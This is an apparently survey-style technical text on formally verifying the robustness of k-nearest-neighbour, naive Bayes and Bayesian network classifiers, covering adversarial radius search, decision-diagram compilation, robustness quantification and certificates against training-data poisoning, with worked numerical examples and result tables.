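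A k-nearest-neighbour classifier divides the inputs into regions, and all inputs in a region have the same k nearest neighbours. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) proves that each region is convex and that n stored points produce at most "n choose k" regions. A region has at most k(n − k) sides, one for each way to replace one of its k neighbours with another stored point. For 60,000 stored images, the limits are as follows.

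| k | Regions | Sides per region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 59,999 |
| 3 | 3.6 × 10^13 | 179,991 |
| 5 | 6.5 × 10^21 | 299,975 |

For any fixed k, checking every region still takes polynomial time in n, but the exponent grows with k, so this is impractical. Checking only a few nearby regions is faster but doesn't guarantee finding the smallest change, and according to *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020), it still takes too much computation for real-world datasets with many features.

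### Searching outwards

*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2021) presented GeoAdEx, a search that visits regions in order of distance instead of listing them all.

1. Find the k nearest neighbours of the input. They determine the region that contains it.
2. Compute the distance from the input to each side of the region, and put the sides in a queue with the nearest first.
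3. Take the nearest side from the queue and cross into the region behind it, whose set of neighbours differs by one point.
4. If the vote in the new region gives a different label, the distance to that side is the exact radius. Otherwise, add the new region's sides to the queue and repeat step 3.

The answer is exact because a straight line to any closer input with a different label would cross only sides that come earlier in the queue. If the search runs out of time, it still gives bounds on the radius. The distance to the last side taken from the queue is a lower bound, and the distance to the nearest side found so far that leads to a different label is an upper bound.

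GeoAdEx is slow, and in practice it finds exact answers mostly for k = 1. For larger k, Sitawarin and colleagues save time by considering only the m stored points closest to each current neighbour as possible replacements. This limits each region to k²m sides, but the search may miss a side, which would invalidate the guarantee.

With k = 3, 5 and 7, the approximate search found differently labelled inputs closer to the original than other attacks did in the vast majority of experiments. Its average distance was up to 25% smaller than the next-best attack's. The advantage was greatest when points from different classes were mixed, where Sitawarin and colleagues report results up to five times better. The experiments used inputs of at most 54 numbers, compared with 784 pixels for an MNIST digit.

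### Quick bounds for any k

A much simpler certificate uses the gap between the distances to the kth and (k+1)th nearest points. If the input moves by r, no distance changes by more than r, so the set of neighbours stays the same if r is less than half the gap. For k = 1, the input (1, 1) and the stored points (0, 0) and (4, 0), the certified radius is (3.16 − 1.41)/2 = 0.87, while the true radius is 1.

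If the stored points may also move by up to r, the safe distance is a quarter of the gap. Sumiya (2026), in *Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures*, proves this for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality and shows that no larger fraction would always be safe. The safe distance can be tiny. For 585 particles in a simulated fluid flow, with k = 5, every neighbour set was certain to stay the same only for movements of up to about 0.000001. The condition is also stricter than a classifier needs, because replacing one neighbour with another of the same class does not change the vote.

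Wang, Liu and colleagues extended their lower bound to larger k in a way that does take the classes into account. Suppose the stored points lie on a line, with class A at 0, 1 and 2 and class B at 6, 8 and 9, and the input is 1. With k = 3, the label changes only if at least two class B points are each nearer than all but one of the class A points. The bisectors between 6 and the three class A points are 2, 2.5 and 3 from the input. One class A point may stay nearer than 6, so the verifier takes the second-largest distance, 2.5. The same calculation gives 3.5 for the point 8 and 4 for the point 9. The label change needs two class B points, so the bound is the second-smallest of the three results, 3.5.

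In this example the bound is exact, because the label changes at 4.5, where the point at 8 becomes nearer than the point at 1. With more dimensions, the bisectors face in different directions, and the bound may be too low. The time needed to compute the bound does not depend on k. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the bound on images of the digits 0 and 8, along with an attack that solves only a few well-chosen convex problems.

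| k | Lower bound | Attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 | 1.55 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 | 1.73 |

They call these bounds tight, but that is fair only for k = 1. As k grows, the lower bound falls slightly while the attack distance rises by half. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether a larger k makes the classifier more robust or only makes the nearest successful change harder to find.

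### Enclosing the distances

Abstract interpretation addresses the narrower question of whether the label can change within a given box around the input. NAVe, a tool from a team that includes SAVer's developers, computes the range of possible distances between inputs in the box and each stored point. If these ranges show that a point must be among the k nearest, its vote is certain. For the remaining votes, NAVe finds the fewest and the most each class could get, much as SAVer does with its 45 machines.

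Intervals lose precision here for the same reason as before. In the two-point example, suppose that both coordinates of (1, 1) may change by up to ε. The squared distance to (0, 0) is largest when both coordinates are 1 + ε, and the squared distance to (4, 0) is smallest at (1 + ε, 1 − ε). Interval arithmetic compares these two values even though they come from different inputs, so it proves that the label is constant only for ε below 0.67. A zonotope keeps track of the shared coordinates, so most of the error cancels. If it encloses the squared terms of each distance separately, the label can be proved constant up to ε = 0.83, compared with a true limit of 1.

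The team tested NAVe on seven standard datasets, with each feature scaled from 0 to 1 and with k = 1, 3, 5 and 7. The table gives the largest change per feature for which NAVe, using zonotopes, certified more than 80% of the test inputs for every value of k and for both straight-line and L1 distance.

| Dataset | Change per feature |
|---|---|
| Australian credit applications | 0.1 |
| Breast cancer | 0.05 |
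| Fourclass (two features), pen-written digits | 0.03 |
| Diabetes, printed letters, satellite images | 0.005 |

The share of inputs on which the classifier was provably both stable and correct could be much lower, such as about 60% on the diabetes data for changes of up to 0.005.

NAVe can also check whether the classifier's answer changes when only a person's race or gender changes. It tries every category, so the result is exact. On average over the four values of k, the answer stayed the same for 64.7% of people when race changed in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and for 83.8% when gender changed in a German credit dataset. The slowest certificates, for COMPAS with both categories and numbers changing, took about four minutes per person on a small single-processor machine. Encoding the categories had increased the number of features from 10 to 370.

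NAVe leaves some robust inputs uncertified because its enclosures are approximate. *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella, 2025) removes this limitation with a sound and complete method. The method divides the space into cubes and builds a graph that records which stored points can be nearer than others to inputs in the box. It then follows paths of k points through the graph to find which votes are possible. Ranzato and colleagues report that it certifies significantly more inputs than earlier methods and still scales well. Checking a fixed box helps it scale, because the box usually overlaps only a small share of the regions that a search for the exact radius might have to visit.

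### Noisy labels and the choice of k

The methods so far analyse one set of stored points. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, studied how the robustness radius changes as the number n of stored points grows without limit. Their analysis covers two classes and straight-line distance, and they found that the change depends on k.

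Their first theorem concerns a k that stays fixed as n grows. It makes three assumptions about an input x:

- The inputs come from a distribution with a density, so they do not pile up on single points.
- The label at x is noisy, meaning that both classes have a probability above zero there.
- These probabilities change continuously near x.

Under these assumptions, the robustness radius at x shrinks to zero as the amount of stored data grows. With enough data, any ball around x, however small, contains many non-overlapping smaller balls that each hold at least k stored points. In each smaller ball, there is some chance that the k points nearest to the centre all have label 0, and some chance that they all have label 1. With enough smaller balls, both cases will occur, so the original ball will contain inputs to which the classifier gives different labels.

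For example, suppose that 90% of labels are 1 everywhere. With k = 3, the chance that three neighbours all have label 0 is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. But among 5,000 separate groups of three, the chance that at least one consists entirely of zeros is over 99%. With a larger fixed k, it takes more groups for an all-zero group to become likely, but it still does as the number of groups grows.

In this example, the robustness radius of a one-neighbour classifier goes to zero in the limit, but the classifier is still right on 82% of new inputs. When labels are noisy, high test accuracy is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

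The second theorem applies when k grows with n at least as fast as √(d n log n), where d is the number of features. The classifier's robustness then approaches that of the Bayes optimal classifier, which knows the true probabilities and always chooses the more likely label. With this many neighbours, the average label among the k nearest points is close to its expected value at every input simultaneously. The vote therefore agrees with the optimal answer throughout the neighbourhood of x, as long as the more likely label is the same throughout and its probability stays clearly above one half. The theorem does not guarantee robustness at inputs where the optimal classifier is not robust.

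This requires a very large k. For 60,000 images with 784 pixels, √(d n log n) is about 22,700, more than a third of the stored points, before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant. By the same formula, k would fall to 1% of the stored points only with about 147 million of them. Reaching the best possible accuracy requires only that k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero, which allows much smaller values. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri left open whether robustness needs the faster growth and what happens between the two cases.

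The first theorem does not apply where labels are certain, but *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) proves that a one-neighbour classifier is robust in that case. This may help explain why such a classifier did much better on MNIST than on Fashion-MNIST, since people rarely disagree about a digit but may confuse a shirt with a coat.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also tried to make a small k safer by removing stored points whose labels conflict with those around them. This can help because of the gap argument. If the stored point nearest to an input is at distance t, and no point of another class lies within s of that stored point, then moving the input by less than s/2 − t cannot change its label. Their method keeps the points with high-confidence labels, then removes as few others as possible until points with opposite labels are far enough apart.

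They tested it with attacks, since they knew of no general way to certify the result. It withstood the attacks better than an ordinary one-neighbour classifier on an artificial dataset with two features and on a dataset about the age of shellfish. On images of the digits 1 and 7, it did slightly worse when the changes to the images were small and better when they were large.

### Distances between learned features

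Distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of similarity for complex photographs, so developers may compare learned features instead. The simplest way to get these features is to multiply each input by a trained matrix. The squared terms still cancel, so the exact method for one neighbour still works.

A neural network can also compute the features. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) is one of several papers that combine the two kinds of model to try to make networks more robust. The regions then have flat sides in feature space, but the network bends them in input space, so finding the nearest input with a different label is no longer a convex problem.

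A verifier can still get a guaranteed radius in input space by dividing a radius in feature space by an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but a loose bound makes the guaranteed radius very small.

If the classifier uses only one neighbour, a verifier for feedforward networks could also verify the classifier directly. The nearest stored feature vector p_i is the one with the highest value of 2φ(x)·p_i − ‖p_i‖², where φ(x) is the feature vector of the input. This is a linear function of the features, so the classifier is equivalent to the network plus one more layer, with an output for each stored point. However, with 60,000 outputs to compare, even a small network would become a large verification problem.

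Most of the evidence on these combined models comes from attacks. One attack replaces the vote with a smooth function so that it can follow the gradient through both the vote and the network. It handles large k but is not guaranteed to find the smallest change. An early version made larger changes than necessary, so the models looked more robust than they were. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* reports that an improved attack defeated several nearest-neighbour defences with much smaller changes than earlier tests had suggested were needed.

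## How is a naive Bayes classifier verified?

A naive Bayes classifier multiplies estimated frequencies, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. With two classes A and B, the score is

log(P(A)/P(B)) + log(P(x_1|A)/P(x_1|B)) + … + log(P(x_n|A)/P(x_n|B)),

and the classifier answers A if the score is positive. The first term reflects how common the two classes are, and each of the others depends on a single feature. This makes robustness almost as easy to verify as for a linear support vector machine, where one division gives the exact radius.

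### Counting changed features

Many naive Bayes classifiers use features that take only a few values, such as whether a word occurs in a message. For these classifiers, the natural question is how many features an attacker has to change to alter the prediction. Suppose the prior term is 0.2 and there are four features.

| Feature | Current term | Lowest possible term | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
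| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The score is 0.2 + 1.5 + 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 2.8. Changing one feature doesn't affect the other terms, so the worst r changes are the ones that cause the r largest drops. One change leaves a score of at least 2.8 − 2.0 = 0.8, which doesn't change the answer, but two changes can lower the score to −0.4 and flip it. The method is sound and complete, and it takes little more time than sorting the drops.

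If each change carries its own penalty, as in the game between a spammer and a filter that Dalvi and colleagues studied, the attacker needs drops that add up to more than 2.8 with the smallest total penalty. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general but manageable if the penalties are small whole numbers.

The calculation allows every combination of feature values, including some that may never occur together. A proof of robustness is still valid, but a reported flip may involve an impossible input.

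The drops also show which features are enough to guarantee the answer. If feature 2 keeps its value, the other three can lower the score by at most 2.5, so the answer stays A whatever their values. Feature 1 alone is also enough, but features 3 and 4 together are not. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) showed that finding one such minimal set takes log-linear time, roughly the time needed for sorting. Earlier exact methods could take exponential time and memory.

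### More classes and continuous features

With several classes, the verifier repeats the calculation for each class other than the winner, since each has its own terms and drops. The exact answer is the smallest number of changes that lets any of these classes overtake the winner. SAVer loses precision with several classes because it has to combine the votes of many support vector machines. Naive Bayes avoids this loss because it has one score per class.

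For continuous features, developers often assume that the values in each class follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The term for a value x is then

log(σ_B/σ_A) + (x − μ_B)²/(2σ_B²) − (x − μ_A)²/(2σ_A²).

If σ is the same in both classes, the squares of x cancel and the term is linear; otherwise it is a parabola. If x may change by up to ε, the term is lowest at one end of the permitted interval or at the parabola's turning point. The verifier checks these points for each feature and adds up the minima, which again gives an exact answer.

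Suppose class A has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and class B has mean 3 and standard deviation 2. At x = 0 the term is 1.82, and if x may change by up to 1, it can fall to 0.69. At x = −5 the term is −3.81, which favours B. Although −5 is nearer to A's mean, B's wider distribution has higher density at both extremes. The term keeps falling as x moves further out, so one unbounded feature could overturn any answer. Counting changed features is therefore useful only if feature values are bounded.

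### Turning the classifier into a diagram

Some questions concern all inputs at once, such as whether two classifiers always agree. In *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2003), Chan and Darwiche answered such questions by converting a naive Bayes classifier into an ordered decision diagram. This is a flowchart that checks the features in a fixed order, and different paths may lead to the same check.

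*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) describes an example classifier that uses four yes-or-no features to decide whether a university admits a student. The prior term is −0.85, and the paper's probabilities give the following terms.

| Feature | Term if yes | Term if no |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 2.26 | −3.11 |
| Good grades | 2.18 | −3.39 |
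| First application | 1.25 | −0.98 |
| Passed entrance exam | 0.98 | −0.35 |

With the features in this order, five questions reproduce all 16 answers.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Work experience? | go to 2 | go to 3 |
| 2. Good grades? | admit | go to 4 |
| 3. Good grades? | go to 4 | reject |
| 4. First application? | go to 5 | reject |
| 5. Passed entrance exam? | admit | reject |

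Two kinds of applicant reach question 4. Those with work experience but poor grades have a score of −1.98 so far, and those with good grades but no experience have −1.78. The remaining two features can add 2.23 if both are favourable, but at most 0.90 otherwise. An applicant with any score between −2.23 and −0.90 therefore needs both to be favourable, so the two paths can share the rest of the diagram. Chan and Darwiche's algorithm computes such an interval for every node. When a new path's score falls inside an existing node's interval, the algorithm connects the path to that node instead of building a new one.

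Once the diagram exists, it is easy to count the inputs that lead to a given answer. Question 5 leads to admission for one of two possible applicants, so question 4 does for one of four. Question 2 leads to admission for five of eight and question 3 for one of eight, so the classifier admits six of the 16 possible applicants. Shih and colleagues studied a classifier that predicts a US Congress member's party from 16 votes, and found that it answers "Republican" for 32,256 of the 65,536 possible voting records. These counts give every input equal weight, however unlikely it is.

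To compare two classifiers, a program builds both diagrams with the same feature order and checks whether they are equivalent, in time proportional to their combined size. This shows, for example, whether rounding the probabilities changes any answer. A diagram can also be used to compute the average robustness over all inputs. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) does this for neural networks with two-valued units. In the admissions example, the answer flips after one change for 12 of the 16 inputs and after two for the other four, so the average robustness is 1.25.

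### How large do the diagrams get?

With n features of b values each, there are b^n possible inputs, but the diagram's size grows only in proportion to b^(n/2). After k questions, there are at most b^k nodes, because there are only b^k paths. There are also not many more than b^(n−k) nodes, the number of ways to complete the input, because two scores need separate nodes only if they lead to different answers for at least one completion. The first limit is small near the top of the diagram, and the second is small near the bottom.

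Diagrams for real data were often much smaller than this limit. Chan and Darwiche tried at least 100 feature orders for each classifier and reported the smallest diagram.

| Data | Features | Possible inputs | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 16 | 65,536 | 396 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 10^9 | 4,405 |
| Chess endgames | 36 | 10^11 | 59,905 |
| Mushrooms | 22 | 10^14 | 43,638 |

A diagram with about 60,000 nodes took less than five seconds to build. Chan and Darwiche attribute the diagrams' small sizes to the many estimated probabilities that were exactly 0 or 1. Developers often add a small constant to every count to avoid such probabilities, so their diagrams may be larger. For classifiers with random probabilities, the diagrams had half to two-thirds as many nodes as the limit.

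Chan and Darwiche considered about 50 features practical, which is far too few for a spam filter with thousands of words. There is probably no method that is fast in all cases, because Shih and colleagues proved that building the diagram is NP-hard. Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They construct a classifier in which each feature either adds or subtracts one of the numbers, so an input scores zero exactly when it splits the numbers evenly. Reversing every feature reverses the sign of the score, so exactly half of the inputs have a positive score unless an even split exists, in which case fewer than half do. Counting the positive inputs in the diagram would therefore show whether an even split exists.

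### Rules for Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a set of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Naive Bayes is the special case in which the only arrows lead from the class to each feature. *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) extended the conversion to more general networks. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) used decision diagrams to check how such classifiers behave.

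In *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks*, Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024) also convert the diagram into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a formula true. They define two kinds of query.

- An if-then query checks whether every input that meets certain conditions gets a particular answer. The solver looks for an input that meets the conditions and gets the other answer. If there is none, the rule holds.
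- A monotonicity query checks whether the answer changes at most once as one feature increases. The formula contains three copies of the classifier with increasing values of that feature, and the solver looks for a pattern such as yes, no, yes.

The monotonicity query is weak for loan decisions because it passes a classifier that switches from approval to refusal as an applicant gets richer. Such a classifier changes its answer only once, which the query allows. The published algorithm also does not require the features that the user leaves open to have the same values in all three copies. Unless the program adds this condition, a counterexample could compare three applicants who also differ in those features.

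Stepka and colleagues measured running times on public networks, averaging over 20 random queries for each.

| Network | Variables | Levels in the diagram | Building the diagram | Average query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asia | 8 | 3 | 2.0 s | 0.0003 s |
| child | 20 | 8 | 4.5 s | 0.018 s |
| alarm | 37 | 12 | 220 s | 6.6 s |
| win95pts | 76 | 17 | 280 s | 3.4 s |

Building the diagram takes most of the time, but a user builds it only once per network. The problems are small despite their number of variables. Seventeen two-valued features have only 131,072 combinations, which is few enough to try them all.

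In a case study, the team trained ten networks on 70% of a set of 10,000 credit records, kept the rest for testing, and wrote 11 rules describing applicants who should get a positive rating. The best network satisfied seven rules, and five networks satisfied none. Accuracy on the test data did not reveal these failures. It ranged from 68.1% to 72.4%, and two of the three most accurate networks broke every rule. However, one applicant is enough to break a rule, and the solver does not check whether such an applicant is likely to exist. The network that satisfied seven rules was one of three that failed a monotonicity query about an applicant's assets.

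### Why general networks are harder

In naive Bayes, a feature's term does not depend on the other features. If arrows connect the features, the effect of one change may depend on another. Subtracting the largest drops then no longer works, because two changes that are harmless separately may flip the answer together.

Even a single answer can be hard to compute, because if some variables are unobserved, probabilities must be added up over all their possible combinations. This is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, studied graphical models, including Bayesian networks, that combine the outputs of several neural networks with rules such as "a cat is an animal". They proved that certifying robustness is at least as hard as this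 kind of counting, though they found tight bounds for one family of Bayesian networks.

Monotonicity is even harder to verify. In 2004, van der Gaag, Bodlaender and Feelders proved in *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* that deciding whether a network is monotone is complete for the complexity class coNP^PP. Roughly, a verifier has to rule out exponentially many possible counterexamples, and checking each one is a counting problem.

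### What if the estimated probabilities are wrong?

So far the input has changed while the classifier stayed the same. But a naive Bayes classifier's probabilities are estimates, often from few records, and different estimates might change its answer.

Chan and Darwiche's intervals solve a simple version of this problem. In one example, three tests detect pregnancy, and the classifier answers yes if the probability is at least 90%. The estimated probability before any test is 87%. Any value from 68.4% up to 97.0% (the interval at the top of the diagram) would give the same answers for all eight combinations of test results. This covers an error in only one of the estimates.

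The naive credal classifier, which Zaffalon introduced in 2002, allows for errors in all the estimated distributions. It replaces each one with a set of possible distributions and returns every class that could be the right choice. If it returns several classes, the data are not enough to choose between them. The user has to choose the size of the sets of distributions.

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, avoid this decision by enlarging the sets until the answer changes. The size at which it changes is that prediction's robustness value. In their main version, a share ε of every estimated distribution may be replaced by any other distribution. In the worst case, each probability p in the predicted class's product falls to (1 − ε)p, and each one in another class's product rises to (1 − ε)p + ε. The answer is safe exactly when the predicted class's product is still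 larger than every other class's, and a simple search finds the ε at which this stops being true.

For example, if two classes are equally common and the two observed feature values have probabilities 0.8 and 0.6 in class A, and 0.3 and 0.4 in class B, multiplying these by the class probability of 0.5 gives 0.24 for A and 0.06 for B. A therefore has a probability of 80%, and the robustness value is 0.18. If the first feature value were ten times rarer in both classes, with probabilities of 0.08 and 0.03, the probability of A would still be 80%, but the robustness value would be only 0.06, because the same error is proportionally larger when the estimates are small.

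### Does low robustness predict wrong answers?

Detavernier and De Bock first tested this on artificial data with three classes and four features. They ranked predictions by robustness and measured accuracy on the highest-ranked ones. With 100 training records from the same distribution as the test data, robustness worked about as well as standard measures of uncertainty. It worked better than those measures when there were fewer records or when the training data came from a different distribution.

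The advantage is less clear on real data. In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (March 2026), Detavernier and De Bock compared the robustness value with six uncertainty measures on 14 datasets. They scored each measure by rejecting more and more of the least reliable predictions and averaging the accuracy of those that remained. The robustness value came first on six datasets. With only 50 training records and 20% of their feature values corrupted, it came first on nine.

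Counting wins somewhat favours the robustness value, because the six uncertainty measures split the remaining wins. Averaged over the 14 datasets, the robustness value scored 88.7% and the best uncertainty measure, which combines the predictions of ten classifiers trained on resampled data, scored 89.6%. With few and corrupted records, the robustness value scored higher, at 84.2% to 83.4%.

They also tried a simpler robustness value, based on perturbing the classifier's whole joint distribution at once. It did worse on its own, but combining its ranking with that of an uncertainty measure beat both separate rankings on eight of the 14 datasets.

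*Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, September 2026) added two more ways to limit the errors. Total variation lets any probability move by up to a fixed amount, so a rare value's probability can fall to zero. Chi-squared divergence allows larger absolute errors in middling probabilities than in those near 0 or 1. The table gives the average accuracy on 11 datasets after the least reliable predictions are rejected.

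| Share rejected | Replaced share ε | Total variation | Chi-squared | Best uncertainty measure overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.1% | 82.0% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| 25% | 85.1% | 84.7% | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| 75% | 91.2% | 90.5% | 91.6% | 91.3% |
| 90% | 92.6% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

Low robustness therefore predicts wrong answers about as well as the best uncertainty measure does. Robustness values also have the practical advantage of not requiring the classifier to be retrained. If some training records lack feature values, a different exact check is available. *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data* (2023) shows that checking a single input this way takes time proportional to the size of the dataset.

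A robustness value of 0.18 is exact, but like a certificate of local robustness, it does not guarantee that the prediction is correct. It measures how much error the prediction can withstand, but the actual error is unknown. The main version of the measure also compares the classifier only with other naive Bayes classifiers, so it does not cover errors caused by features that are not really independent. All the experiments used discrete features, and Detavernier and De Bock removed the continuous features from the real datasets.

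## Can a guarantee cover changes to the training data?

The robustness values for naive Bayes allow for errors in the estimated probabilities, whatever their cause. One possible cause is data poisoning, in which somebody changes the training data to change the trained model's predictions. The threat is realistic when developers collect data from the web. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Carlini and colleagues that $60 would have been enough to poison several widely used datasets.

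A certificate against poisoning usually concerns a single input. It proves that the classifier would give this input the same answer after training on any dataset that differs from the real one in at most n records. An attacker may remove records, insert new ones, or change the labels of existing ones. Replacing a record combines a removal and an insertion.

Nobody can check all these datasets one by one, since there are more than 10^530 ways to remove 180 records from 60,000. A deep network would also have to be retrained on each dataset, because a single record can affect every weight. With a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, one can see directly which records could change an answer.

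### A vote of four to one

Suppose k = 5, and four of the five nearest neighbours have label A and one has label B. If an attacker removes one of the four, the sixth-nearest record takes its place. At worst it has label B, and A still wins by 3 to 2. Removing two of the four changes the answer only if the sixth- and seventh-nearest records both have label B.

Other kinds of change are equally harmless the first time but differ the second time.

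| Change | Worst vote after one | Do two flip the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a record | 3 to 2 | only if the 6th and 7th nearest are both B |
| Insert a record | 3 to 2 | only if the 4th and 5th nearest are both A |
| Change a label | 3 to 2 | yes |
| Replace a record | 3 to 2 | yes |

A related method, radius nearest neighbours, counts every record within a fixed distance, so when one is removed, no other record takes its place. If the vote is again 4 to 1, A stays ahead after any two removals or insertions (at worst 2 to 1, 3 to 2 or 4 to 3), but after two replacements A can lose 2 to 3. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) derives the general rule that such a vote tolerates about twice as many insertions and deletions as replacements.

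Voting can also certify predictions of numbers. Suppose the neighbours have the values 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the prediction must not exceed 5.4. If the prediction is the median, this is a vote of 4 to 1, because four values are below the limit and one is above it. The method would not work with the mean, which a single extreme value can move by any amount.

### How large a lead is enough?

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, turned this counting into a general certificate. If the winning label has s_a votes and the runner-up has s_b, the answer survives any

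⌈(s_a − s_b)/2⌉ − 1

changes, where the brackets mean rounding up and a tie counts as a defeat. For a vote of 4 to 1, this gives one change. The formula is exact for replacements and changed labels, because the attacker can always transfer votes from the winner to the runner-up one at a time. For removals alone it may be too cautious, since the records that move up may also have the winning label.

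With k = 5, even a unanimous vote is safe against only two changes. Jia, Liu and colleagues therefore used k = 5,000 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although a larger k lowers accuracy on untampered data. They measured distances between simple hand-designed image features.

They compared nearest neighbours with two methods that train many classifiers on different parts of the data and let them vote. One of these, deep partition aggregation, divides the records into separate groups and trains one classifier on each. Replacing a record can affect two of these classifiers, the one that loses the old record and the one that gets the new one. With nearest neighbours, each change corrupts only one vote. When an attacker could change 1,000 MNIST records in any way, the certified accuracy of radius nearest neighbours was 40.8% higher than that of deep partition aggregation and 22.9% higher than that of the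 other method, bagging. (These figures are probably differences in percentage points.)

Part of this advantage comes from certifying several inputs together. Suppose the classifier gives two inputs different labels, each with a lead of five votes, and the attacker can replace three records. Three replacements are enough to flip either answer alone. To flip both, the attacker could place the three new records where they count against both inputs, which reduces each lead to two. The attacker must then also remove at least two records with each input's winning label. Because the labels differ, this takes four removals, and the attacker has only three, so at least one answer stays the same. Joint certification raised the certified accuracy in the MNIST test by 15.1%. It does not work for ordinary k-nearest neighbours, because an inserted record also pushes out an existing neighbour.

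Better features also raised the certified accuracy of k-nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10, by 43.0% when an attacker could change 500 records. The features came from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. However, the certificate assumes that nobody poisoned CLIP's training data, which is a large assumption for a dataset of that size.

### When the data also determine k

Developers often choose k by cross-validation. They divide the training data into groups, classify each group using the others, and pick the k with the fewest errors. A poisoned record can then change an answer even if it is far from the input. In the example with five neighbours, if the single B record is the nearest, the answer is A for k = 5 but B for k = 1. A few distant records could therefore change the answer by changing which k has the fewest errors.

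Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, call the approach of Jia, Liu and colleagues unsound because it ignores how changes to the training data can affect the choice of k. The criticism is fair if the developer chooses k from the same data, but the certificates are valid if k stays fixed.

Li and colleagues start from a dataset that may already contain up to n poisoned records and ask whether the classifier would give the same answer without them, so their tool considers only removals. It works in three steps.

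1. Quick check. For every k that cross-validation might choose, the tool takes the k + n nearest neighbours and deletes n records with the winning label. If the same label wins every time, and for every k, the answer is certain to stay the same. This check is sound but incomplete, and it usually takes less than a second because it skips cross-validation.
2. Narrowing the search. If the quick check fails, the tool works out for each k how many nearby records an attacker would have to remove at the very least. It then ignores every set of removals that contains fewer.
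3. Looking for a counterexample. The tool tries the remaining sets one by one. For each, it updates the cross-validation errors only for records that the removal could affect, chooses k again and classifies the input. A different answer disproves robustness, and the removed records are the evidence. If the tool has tried every set without finding one, it certifies the answer.

On the Iris dataset, which has 135 training records, checking every way to remove up to two records took an average of 3,086 seconds per input, while the tool gave the same results in five seconds.

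The larger tests used a limit of 30 minutes per input.

| Dataset | Training records | Removals allowed | Certified | Disproved | Unknown | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 135 | 3 | 87% | 7% | 7% | 120 s |
| Digits | 1,617 | 16 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 19 s |
| Human activity | 9,784 | 97 | 72% | 27% | 1% | 21 s |
| Letters | 18,999 | 190 | 6% | 94% | 0% | 4 s |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 180 | 75% | 23% | 2% | 47 s |
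| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 150 | 36% | 64% | 0% | 558 s |

The small number of examples per class helps explain the result for letters. Each of the 26 letters has only about 730 examples, so 190 removals can eliminate about a quarter of one letter's examples. In MNIST, 180 removals are about 3% of the examples of one digit.

Allowing more removals can reduce the share of inputs the tool leaves undecided. On MNIST, it left 10% undecided when it considered one removal, but only 2% when it considered 180. With 180 removals, it certified fewer answers but found many more counterexamples.

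Li and colleagues report that the certificate of Jia, Liu and colleagues left undecided 38% of the MNIST inputs and at least 90% of those in the other five datasets. But that certificate, as published, also covers replaced and relabelled records, which are harder to withstand. The percentages in the table include stable answers even when they are wrong, so they are not comparable with certified accuracy.

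### Flipped labels in a support vector machine

In a support vector machine, changing one label can change the weights of all the training records. The attacker's problem therefore contains the training problem, because evaluating each set of labels the attacker might choose requires knowing which weights training would produce.

Sabanayagam and colleagues found an exact way to combine the two problems for any kernel. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so a list of equations and inequalities identifies its solutions. Some of these conditions multiply a label by a weight. Because a label is either −1 or 1, linear constraints can express these products exactly. The result is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a solver can search it for the most harmful set of labels.

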